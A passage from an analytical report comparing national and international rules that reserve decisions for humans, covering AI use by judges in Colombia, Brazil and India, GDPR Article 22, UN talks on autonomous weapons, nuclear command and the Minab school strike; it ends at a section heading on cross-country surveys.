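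Colombia's rule came out of a dispute about an autistic boy, whom the court calls by the pseudonym Emilio. His mother, who lived in extreme poverty, wanted his health insurer to waive the fees for his therapy and pay for transport to it. She won, and an appeal judge upheld the result in January 2023. His ruling reproduced the questions he had asked ChatGPT, including whether courts should grant claims like hers, and its answers.

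In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered whether a judge who used ChatGPT had decided a case himself. It concluded that he had, because he set out the law, the precedent and the solution in his ruling before turning to the chatbot. It then laid down a general rule that the "natural judge", the one the law designates in advance, must be human. If AI makes a decision without a judge's own assessment, the decision is invalid, however simple the case.

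The court argued mainly that a program lacks the standing to judge, because Colombia's constitution requires the judges of its highest courts to be lawyers and citizens by birth. It also worried about ChatGPT's competence, because the answers had changed when it put the judge's questions to ChatGPT again more than a year later. The court asked ChatGPT whether it could issue a judgment, and took its negative answer as a sign that the tool knew its limits. This is weak evidence, because developers train models how to describe themselves.

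Colombian judges may use AI to schedule hearings, search case law, and correct or summarise text, but not to interpret facts or evidence. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers the courts, explained in a summary of the Corte Constitucional's ruling that judges may not ask a general-purpose chatbot how to resolve a case. Emilio's judge had done something very similar, but his ruling was upheld because his own reasoning appeared before the chatbot's answers. A judge could easily consult a chatbot first and still put its answers last. The Corte Constitucional noted that such use had come to light only when judges declared it.

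### The EU, Brazil and India

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies software as "high-risk" if it is meant to help judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The stated reasons are bias, error and opacity. Such software is legal, but its makers must test and document it, and design it so that people can oversee and override it. Tools for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, are exempt from these duties.

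The Act's closest equivalent to the Chinese rule is the statement that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". It appears in recital 61, which is part of the preamble. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty by themselves, and no article of the Act forbids a member state to appoint a machine as a judge. (The right to a fair trial probably would.)

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has since amended the Act to delay them. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses such as those in courts, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

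Brazil allows its judges much more help from AI than Colombia does. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) lets them use generative AI to help draft rulings, but not as an "autonomous instrument" for deciding cases without their own interpretation and review. Courts may also develop software that weighs evidence or draws legal conclusions if they treat it as high-risk and audit it. Workload may be one reason Brazil allows this. By the council's count, Brazilian judges closed about 2,000 cases each in 2023, more than eight per working day.

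The resolution is stricter than the others about what software may measure. It bans basing rulings on tools that rate people's personality or behaviour to predict reoffending, so a Brazilian court could not rely on a score like the one used for parole in Louisiana. It also bans tools that rank people by their social situation to judge whether their claims or testimony are plausible.

In 2023, a judge of India's Punjab and Haryana High Court consulted ChatGPT in a bail case, causing heated controversy, according to SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025). Kerala's High Court issued the country's first judicial AI policy in July 2025. The policy bars the state's district judges from using AI "to arrive at any findings, reliefs, order or judgment under any circumstances", because judges are fully responsible for their judgments. According to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy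 for use of AI*, they may use approved tools for translation, if a qualified person checks the result, and for scheduling under supervision. They should avoid ChatGPT and DeepSeek, partly to keep case details confidential.

These rules differ most in what happens after a judge has used AI.

| Rule | Legal force | Who learns that a judge used AI | If a judge breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 | Nationwide judicial policy | Not specified | No penalty named |
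| Colombia, 2024 | Constitutional ruling | The parties, with a full explanation | A decision made by AI is invalid, and the judge has breached a legal duty |
| EU, 2024 | Binding regulation, but the sentence on final decisions is in a recital | People affected by a high-risk system, once the duties apply | Fines for breaches of the high-risk duties, though each state decides whether public bodies can be fined |
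| Brazil, 2025 | Binding on every court except the Supreme Federal Court | The court's internal log, and the parties if the judge chooses | Monitoring "without disciplinary character", though the committee can refer a breach elsewhere |
| Kerala, 2025 | Mandatory for district courts | The court's own audit record | Disciplinary action |

A Colombian litigant can therefore challenge the use of AI on appeal, while a Brazilian litigant may never learn that AI was used. Telangana Today's *AI tools not for decision making* (2025) confirms the penalties in Kerala, where the threat of discipline may also discourage judges from recording their use of AI.

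### Article 22 and the SCHUFA case

Most automated decisions about people never reach a court. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, covers those made by companies and public bodies. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A company that breaches it risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

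The right has three exceptions:

1. The automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

Under Article 22's exceptions for contracts and consent, the person can still request human intervention, give their side and contest the result. If an online lender can show that automation is necessary, it may let software refuse 1,000 applicants and have staff review only the 30 who complain. Article 22 therefore often gives people a right to appeal to a human, which is weaker than a right to have a human make the decision.

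The word "solely" is the obvious weakness, and the EU's Court of Justice addressed it in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving a bad score. When OQ asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the banks made the decisions.

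The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on that score. The judges reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to explain anything, since SCHUFA would not be making a decision and the bank would not know how the score worked. They also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

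The judgment treats the maker of a score as the decision-maker when everyone who uses the score follows it "strongly", but it doesn't define that word. If one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores and another refuses 60, the judgment clearly covers the first case, but lawyers could dispute whether it covers the second.

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people and offer them a human review, although stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a clerk only pressing a button shouldn't count as meaningful involvement.

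### International promises

In November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It states that, "as a rule", "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". It also calls for "final human determination" when a decision is hard to reverse. Pope Leo's encyclical took a similar position more than four years later.

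The phrase "as a rule" allows for exceptions such as implanted defibrillators. Under the Recommendation, people may also cede control to AI in limited contexts, as long as humans make that choice and remain responsible. A health ministry could therefore decide once to let software allocate intensive care beds and argue that it had complied. The Recommendation isn't binding, and governments mainly report on their own progress.

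In 2025, UNESCO published guidelines for courts that include human oversight among their principles. It had earlier surveyed judges, lawyers and other court professionals in 96 countries. Of those who replied, 44% had used AI tools in their work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidance or offered training. The respondents may have been unusually interested in AI, but many were clearly using it without guidance from their organisations.

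On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), in "We need to draw a line in the sand", announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham was mainly concerned about AI that improves itself without human direction. Britain wants people to be able to stop such a system, and it also lets software decide on loans. These positions are consistent only if "human control" doesn't require a human to decide each case. Governments could easily sign the compact without noticing that they disagree about whether it does.

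### When a signature is enough

A rule that a human must decide is easy to satisfy on paper, because a judge can sign a ruling that software produced and the file will record a human decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly could not do the checking the policies required, and that the promise of oversight made it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools and blame front-line staff for the mistakes.

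From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the digital rights group Panoptykon found they did so in fewer than one case in 100. As with the parole board, a low override rate proves little by itself, but some clerks said they lacked time or worried about what their supervisors would say.

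If someone brings a case, courts can examine whether the person who signed a decision actually reviewed it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions. The judges thought the company had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic, and they applied Article 22 of the GDPR. European data protection authorities had already said that oversight must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result.

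The Gujarat High Court went further in a 2026 policy, the second of its kind in India. As reproduced by TaxGuru, it prohibits using AI to write or substantially compose a judgment "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge", because the reasoning must be the judge's own. Under the policy, weighing evidence and exercising discretion belong to the human mind, guided by conscience. This comes close to a reason based on the act of judging itself.

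Judges have long signed drafts written by their clerks, so Gujarat is holding machines to a stricter standard than people. One defence is that a clerk works under the judge's direction and can be questioned about a doubtful paragraph, though this argument is weaker now that software can answer questions too. A second defence is that a clerk drafts for one judge, while the same model might draft for thousands.

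Gujarat's ban may also be hard to enforce. Judges are allowed to ask AI for an outline of a judgment if they rewrite it, and to have AI improve their wording later. An inspector who saw only the final text would have trouble telling whether the judge had written the draft in between.

Gujarat's policy makes whoever signs AI-generated material solely responsible for it. Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks whether the judge who signs or the program's creator should answer for an error. The policy gives judges a good reason to read the material carefully but does not ensure that they do.

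Records of how a judge worked would be more useful evidence. Brazil's courts must automatically log any use of generative AI in drafting, and Kerala's must record which tool a judge used and how a human verified the result. If a log showed that a judge had signed a draft two minutes after software finished it, without opening the 60-page file, an appeal court would have some evidence that the judge had not reviewed the case. Brazil's Conselho Nacional de Justiça intends its logs for statistics, monitoring and possible audits, so it is unclear whether a litigant could obtain them.

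The AI Act has a stronger safeguard for software that identifies people from a distance, such as by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, although states can relax this for the police and border guards. Both reviewers could still be careless, but if neither knows what the other concluded, an auditor can compare their answers and see how often they disagree.

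### Shared values, borrowing or self-interest

Some of the similarity among the rules from China, Colombia and Kerala comes from copying, which makes it weaker evidence of a worldwide moral consensus than it may appear. Colombia's Corte Constitucional quotes recital 61 of the AI Act almost in full. Tamer (2025), in *Regulação da inteligência artificial no Judiciário brasileiro*, finds that Brazil's resolution follows the Act's method of sorting uses by risk, and traces the resolution's principles to EU ethics guidelines from 2019. Judges who need a policy quickly will look at what others have written, so ten similar texts may represent only two or three independent judgments.

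China is probably one of the states that reached their position independently, at least on this point. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act did not yet contain the sentence about final decisions, so China's Supreme People's Court could not have copied it. The influence might run the other way. China Justice Observer's *SPC Issues Policy on AI Judicial Application* (2023) notes that the court published an English version at the same time, apparently for foreign readers.

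People can also borrow words because they already agree with them. Matching reasons are a better test of shared values than matching words, and here the reasons match only partly. The EU is concerned about bias and error, Colombia about who holds the office, and Gujarat about conscience. China's rules also require AI in the courts to reflect "Core Socialist Values", a requirement European drafters would not have included. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of outcome an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept the same rule without agreeing on why.

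Such an agreement can hold for a long time, but better machines would make it harder to maintain. The EU's reasons would weaken if bias and errors became rare. Colombia's court called human decisions irreplaceable but said its guidance should be reassessed as technology and regulation develop. China's top court ruled out any such reassessment.

Judges may also be protecting their jobs. They wrote the Chinese, Colombian and Indian rules, and professions rarely conclude that machines should replace their members. A French law of 2019 is particularly suspicious. It makes using judges' names from published rulings to analyse or predict their decisions a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. This protects judges from comparisons like the asylum figures that Kahneman and his co-authors cite, but does little to protect defendants from machines. China's rules, by contrast, let software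 check whether judges are consistent.

Judges' self-interest can't explain everything, however, because legislators and governments adopted the AI Act and UNESCO's Recommendation. *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial* (Ramos, 2026) argues that Brazil's National Council of Justice avoided any risk of professional self-dealing because its members include prosecutors, lawyers and members of the public. This is too strong, as nine of the council's 15 members come from the judiciary. But overworked judges also have a selfish reason to hand cases over to AI, and Brazil's generous list of permitted uses suggests that this interest influenced the rules too.

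### Juries and elected judges

England leaves its most serious criminal cases to juries of 12 people with no legal training, which suggests that expertise is not the only reason judges keep decisions. In a murder trial, the judge explains the law and the jury decides whether the defendant is guilty. The jury gives no reasons and can acquit against the evidence. Jurors who do their own research on the case, which could include asking a chatbot about it, commit a criminal offence.

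Cheong Wang, the defendant in *R v Wang* (2005), had been waiting for a train at Clacton-on-Sea with a martial arts sword and a knife in his bag. He said that he practised a traditional martial art. The trial judge thought this was no defence in law and directed the jury to find him guilty, which they did. The House of Lords quashed the conviction, holding that a judge may never direct a jury to convict, however clear the case seems. The same objection would apply to a machine, even if it predicted the jury's verdict perfectly.

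American courts protect the jury in a similar way. Ralph Blakely admitted kidnapping his estranged wife, which carried at most 53 months in prison under Washington State's sentencing rules. The judge found that he had acted with deliberate cruelty and gave him 90. In *Blakely v. Washington* (2004), the US Supreme Court overturned the sentence because the jury had not found the cruelty and Blakely had not admitted it. Justice Antonin Scalia based the decision on the jury's standing to decide, writing that it could not depend on whether juries made criminal justice less efficient or less fair.

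Elections can also give judges standing. Colombia's justices of the peace, whom local communities elect to settle small disputes, don't need a law degree. Mexico began electing its judges, including those on its Supreme Court, in 2025. Only about 13% of voters took part, which makes it harder to claim the winners speak for the public.

Judges sometimes appeal to standing when they discuss AI. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, accepts using AI to proofread a draft opinion, but he told the ABA Journal in *How do judges use generative AI* that decisions should stay with people as "part of the social contract". If he is right, the public could in principle change the terms of that contract. In December 2025 British ministers proposed that judges sitting alone should try many of the cases that now go to juries in England and Wales, mainly to reduce a backlog of almost 80,000 cases.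 Parliament can make that change, but a trial judge cannot take over a case just because the jury seems slow or confused.

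## Negotiations over machines that decide to kill

Few governments have made rules about AI in their courts, but nearly all have voted at the United Nations on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets on their own. Armies already have such weapons, and Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) mentions growing alarm about their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

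### Three reasons to keep the decision with a person

Under the laws of war, soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not attack if the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Critics of autonomous weapons doubt that software can reliably make either judgment. Software can recognise a tank fairly easily, but a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a shepherd or a soldier trying to surrender. There is also no formula for how many civilian deaths the destruction of a bridge would justify. This objection depends on how well the software performs, so it is stronger in a crowded city than on the open sea, and it weakens as the software improves.

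The second reason is responsibility. Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version in "Killer Robots" (2007):

1. Armies may fight only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, the programmer may have warned of its limits, the commander may have been unable to predict what it would do, and nobody can punish the machine.
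3. Therefore armies should not use such weapons.

Many lawyers argue that a state can hold commanders responsible for whatever they launch. Criminal courts would still find it hard to convict them, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. If a commander launches a well-tested weapon in good faith and it kills 20 people at a bus stop, there may be no crime to prosecute. The same is true if an ordinary missile with a faulty fin kills them. This difficulty is a more direct argument for clear rules on liability than for having a human choose each target.

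The third reason is the dignity of the person killed. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that a human being should at least have considered whether the person killed had to die. A machine only matches a pattern in its data. Critics usually object that a gunner firing at a map reference 20 kilometres away doesn't consider the victims individually either. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner's commander still decided to attack that place at that time, though this makes the difference between the gunner and the machine one of degree.

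The objection based on dignity is to the act itself, and it is the only one of the three that would still fully apply if the weapon never made mistakes and the army always accepted the blame. Negotiators have also struggled to get it into an agreed text.

### Arkin's case for the machine

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and related papers that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait to be shot at before it fires. It doesn't panic or want revenge for a dead friend.

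Arkin had evidence that soldiers often fall short. When US Army medical researchers surveyed troops in Iraq in 2006, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants. He also cited the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Under stress, the crew had interpreted new information to fit their belief that a fighter jet was attacking them.

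Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and the army's own rules and block any that failed. He did not claim that robots using it were ready, and he supported a moratorium until somebody could show that they did better than people.

Some critics reply that soldiers' emotions also save lives, since soldiers sometimes hold their fire out of pity or refuse an order to shoot into a crowd. A government planning a massacre might prefer machines that never refuse. A software fault could affect thousands of weapons at once, while a frightened soldier endangers only the people nearby.

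A stronger objection is that Arkin compares the robot with the wrong alternative. An army could give a soldier the same sensors and let the governor block the soldier's unlawful shots. On the *Vincennes*, the computer correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. Software that could block the launch, but not fire, might have prevented those deaths.

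This combination doesn't work everywhere. Incoming missiles can leave a ship's crew only seconds to respond, and in Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. A drone that has lost its link must either continue alone or fail. Arkin's argument therefore defeats the claim that a machine could never comply with the law, but it does little to weaken the other two reasons.

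### Twelve years of talks

Diplomats have discussed these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. They last adopted one in 2003.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", so states that wanted a treaty and states that wanted voluntary guidelines could work on the same draft.

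Support for starting negotiations then grew. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The states agreed on a working description of the weapons, on the need for "control and human judgment", and on measures to reduce risk. A machine-made transcript of the following week's meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, shows what they gave up to reach agreement. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil regretted losing the requirements that weapons be reliable and predictable and that their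 actions be traceable. Norway had wanted a human to authorise any important change to a weapon's mission or targets. Ireland was disappointed that the report no longer included the role of ethical perspectives, which had been the most natural place for the argument from dignity.

The delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, told the meeting that the group's mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done", making the point that states had no excuse to renew it for more discussion.

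### What "meaningful human control" requires

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The phrase has been useful in diplomacy partly because it is hard to argue against. Governments disagree about what it requires, and some avoid using it.

The ICRC interprets control to mean that people should limit what a weapon may attack, where and for how long, and should supervise it and be able to switch it off. An officer who sends a drone to search four square kilometres of desert for tanks for 30 minutes can form a reasonable idea of what it will find. If the same drone searches 400 square kilometres for three days, it may come across a refugee convoy that wasn't there at launch, and which the officer could hardly have considered when deciding to send the drone.

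The United States has preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from a 2012 Pentagon directive. Officers can exercise that judgment well before the attack, when they choose the weapon and the mission, and the appropriate level may be low for a system that shoots down missiles. Russia told the September meeting that human control was important but that each state should choose its forms and methods. That would make it hard for one state to accuse another of having too little control.

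Earlier drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, one delegation wanted to ban every system that did not allow for such judgement and control. Italy's delegate described the agreed version as control and judgment exercised "directly or indirectly". "Indirectly" could cover even limits that an engineer programmed two years before the attack.

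Before the report was adopted, Turkey's delegate said, according to a transcript published by the United Nations, that the text did not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use and did not rule out autonomous functions within limits a human had authorised beforehand. Turkey joined the consensus on that understanding.

States agree that a human must be in control, but some mean control over each attack and others mean control over the mission or the design. A person who sets the limits of a mission decides what kinds of things the weapon may destroy. The dispute is about whether that person has also decided to kill the people the weapon later finds.

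### How a definition can empty a ban

A state can support a ban on autonomous weapons and still keep all the weapons it wants if the definition is narrow enough. China did something like this in 2018. It said that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them, and in a paper that year it listed five features of such a weapon:

1. It is lethal.
2. It operates without any human intervention during the whole task.
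3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately.
5. It can learn and expand its own abilities beyond what people expect.

Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features. A drone with a stop button would fall outside the ban even if nobody was watching it. The fourth feature describes a weapon that the laws of war already prohibit. British military doctrine used to have a similarly narrow definition, which counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent".

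In 2025, states argued over whether to keep the word "lethal" in the definition of autonomous weapons. Some objected that whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it, and that an autonomous weapon can also injure people or destroy a water plant. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the chair tried to compromise by keeping "lethal" but specifying that a system still counted if someone used it without causing death.

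The description that states agreed on in September 2026 is much broader than China's 2018 description. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that the new description depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected versions based on a system's purpose or main function. A manufacturer therefore can't keep a weapon outside the description by calling it defensive or by shipping it with the autonomous mode switched off.

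The working description of autonomous weapons makes an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets" that people have picked out themselves. Under the chair's explanation, the exception applies if an officer identifies a column of 12 tanks and the missiles only divide those tanks among themselves. If the officer tells the missiles to attack any tanks they find in the valley, the system is selecting the targets and the description covers it. The description is provisional, and states can reopen it.

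States also have to agree on what to forbid, which a definition doesn't settle. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. That would rule out attacks on a civilian lorry carrying ammunition, which is a lawful target only because of how someone is using it. Most states at the talks have supported some combination of bans and restrictions, but the final report left out the ban on targeting people.

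### The votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly cannot make binding law on weapons, but it doesn't need consensus, so its votes show who disagrees. Austria led the first resolution in 2023. These are the results in the First Committee, where all member states vote on disarmament:

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
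| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The full Assembly votes again later, and its totals differ slightly. In December 2024, for example, it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions.

The resolutions became more demanding. The first mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and the second set up consultations in New York. The resolution of 29 October 2026 called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Voting in favour therefore committed a government to more in 2026 than in 2023. Even the latest resolution did not require the instrument to be legally binding, which helps explain why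 163 states could support it.

### Where governments stand

Russia has been the most consistent opponent of new restrictions. It told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for them and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does to civilians, a view close to Arkin's. The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against the next two. It favours voluntary norms, and in September it asked for more time to work out how existing law applies. Israel said that the agreed elements left open what form any rules should take.

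India has not voted against a resolution since 2023, but it still wants deliberation rather than a treaty negotiation. Its ambassador warned against stigmatising new technology and said states "inhabit different security realities". In Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Lex International, a Geneva group that funds policy work, lists India with the United States, Russia and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations. China abstained in 2023, and in September 2026 it asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate reached by consensus.

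In 2013, Pakistan became the first state to call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The Holy See also wants a ban, and the pope has forbidden entrusting lethal decisions to machines. The Holy See is a party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but it is only an observer in the UN General Assembly and has no vote there.

Regional groups have supplied much of the pressure for a treaty. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica in February 2023 and called for urgent negotiations on binding rules, and the Caribbean Community issued its own declaration that September. At the experts' last session in 2026, Algeria spoke for the African parties to the CCW and Brazil for 47 states from several regions. Ireland's delegate said that a majority of the parties had now asked for negotiations. States within these regions differ, however. South Africa wants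 a negotiating mandate but warned against taking the talks outside the CCW, while Panama questioned whether the group was worth keeping without such a mandate.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

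The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to Reuters. Negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words and finished after four in the morning on 21 November. The experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on a treaty mandate to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

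The Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement, while the ICRC said it regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate a treaty. Both reactions are reasonable, because the group now has to produce an instrument, which it did not have to do before, but one state can still make sure it is voluntary.

Supporters of a binding treaty could negotiate elsewhere. Governments did this with the treaties on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. In September, Singapore's delegate said that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the states that build autonomous weapons. The landmine treaty did some good even without those three countries, because many others destroyed their stocks and the trade in mines shrank. Autonomous software would be harder to control this way, because engineers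 can add it to cheap drones and it can't be counted like stored mines.

### Nuclear weapons

The big powers have been more willing to reserve decisions about nuclear weapons for humans. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

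The one-sentence statement isn't a treaty, and neither side offered a way to check it. It concerns the decision to launch, but software could also shape that decision through a warning that missiles are on their way. A president with six minutes to respond would formally make the decision but depend heavily on whatever produced the warning.

In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia voted against it. A government may accept in its own statements that these decisions should stay with people and still refuse to let other countries define its obligations.

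Military interest and moral principle both favor human control of nuclear weapons, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake or to lose personal control of the arsenal. The Lima statement is therefore weak evidence that either government objects to machines killing people in general.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how much the principle of human control can leave undecided. American forces used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines satellite images and other intelligence to help officers find and select targets. "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

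That is one target every 86 seconds. The rate alone does not show how carefully people reviewed each target. If 50 officers had worked in parallel around the clock, one officer could have spent 72 minutes on each target. Armies also prepare target lists before a war. To judge whether people really decided, an investigator would need to know who approved each target, how long they spent on it, what they could see and how often they rejected one.

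One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault ("Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery", Outlook India, September 2026). Maven was reportedly running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, the same month).

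Nobody outside the investigation can yet say whether software chose the school, repeated an old error in a database kept by people, or had no role. The lesson depends on what happened. If people ignored warnings, having humans in charge did not protect the children. If officers trusted a recommendation they had no time to check, they made the decision in form only.

A ban on autonomous weapons would probably not have applied. If a person approves each target, as Amodei described, the system falls outside even the broad description of September 2026. The negotiators have spent 12 years on weapons that attack without a person's approval, while software has also been changing what approval involves. A treaty covering Maven would need rules on time and information, such as a minimum review time for any target near a school and a record of what the reviewer looked at.

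### Culture or military interest

If votes on these weapons reflected culture, countries with similar traditions should tend to vote alike. The five that voted no in 2026 have little in common culturally. The United States, Israel, Russia, Belarus and North Korea differ in religion and political system, but most of them have advanced arms industries or are fighting or preparing for a war. (Belarus usually votes with Russia.)

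Countries that share a religion can also disagree. Pakistan and Turkey are both mostly Sunni Muslim, and the same school of Islamic law predominates in both. Pakistan wants a ban, and it faces a richer neighbour that could build these weapons faster. Turkey, a major exporter of armed drones, said in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Religious teaching isn't a reliable guide to a government's position either. Rabbis in Judaism's Conservative movement ruled in 2019 that humans must authorise lethal action, but most of the movement's members live in the United States, and neither the American nor the Israeli government supports binding rules.

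The United States changed its vote between 2024 and 2025. The resolution had become somewhat stronger, but the larger difference was a new president. A country's culture doesn't change that quickly, so at least this vote must reflect something other than culture.

None of this proves that the majority is sincere. Many of the 163 states cannot build autonomous weapons and might one day face them, so they give up little by voting yes. Costa Rica, which hosted the Latin American meeting, has had no army since 1948. Its support for a ban could come from its pacifist tradition, its interest as an unarmed state, or both, and its vote is consistent with all three.

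Better evidence would come from cases where conviction and interest conflict. Researchers could look for:

- states that back a ban although they make or need the weapons;
- governments that bind their own armies before any treaty requires it;
- positions that stay the same after a war begins nearby or a new party takes office;
- governments that reserve other decisions for humans where no military advantage is involved.

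China is a poor example of consistent principle. Its courts are forbidden to let AI replace a judge, however good the technology becomes, but its 2018 definition of autonomous weapons would have allowed nearly any weapon. A general cultural objection to machines making grave decisions should have shaped both positions.

Landmines provide a natural experiment for the third. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had all joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but in 2025 all five moved to leave because they had come to fear a Russian attack, although their moral traditions had not changed. Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty. It has an arms industry and belongs to NATO, yet it has helped lead the push for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Military interest alone does not explain the position, at least for Norway.

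## What surveys across countries found

A government's vote at the United Nations is poor evidence of what its citizens think, so researchers have also asked people directly. Most have asked whether people fear AI in a certain job, trust it, or find it appropriate, and the answers depend heavily on which question they asked. Few have asked whether a decision must stay with a human.

### Fear of AI in six jobs

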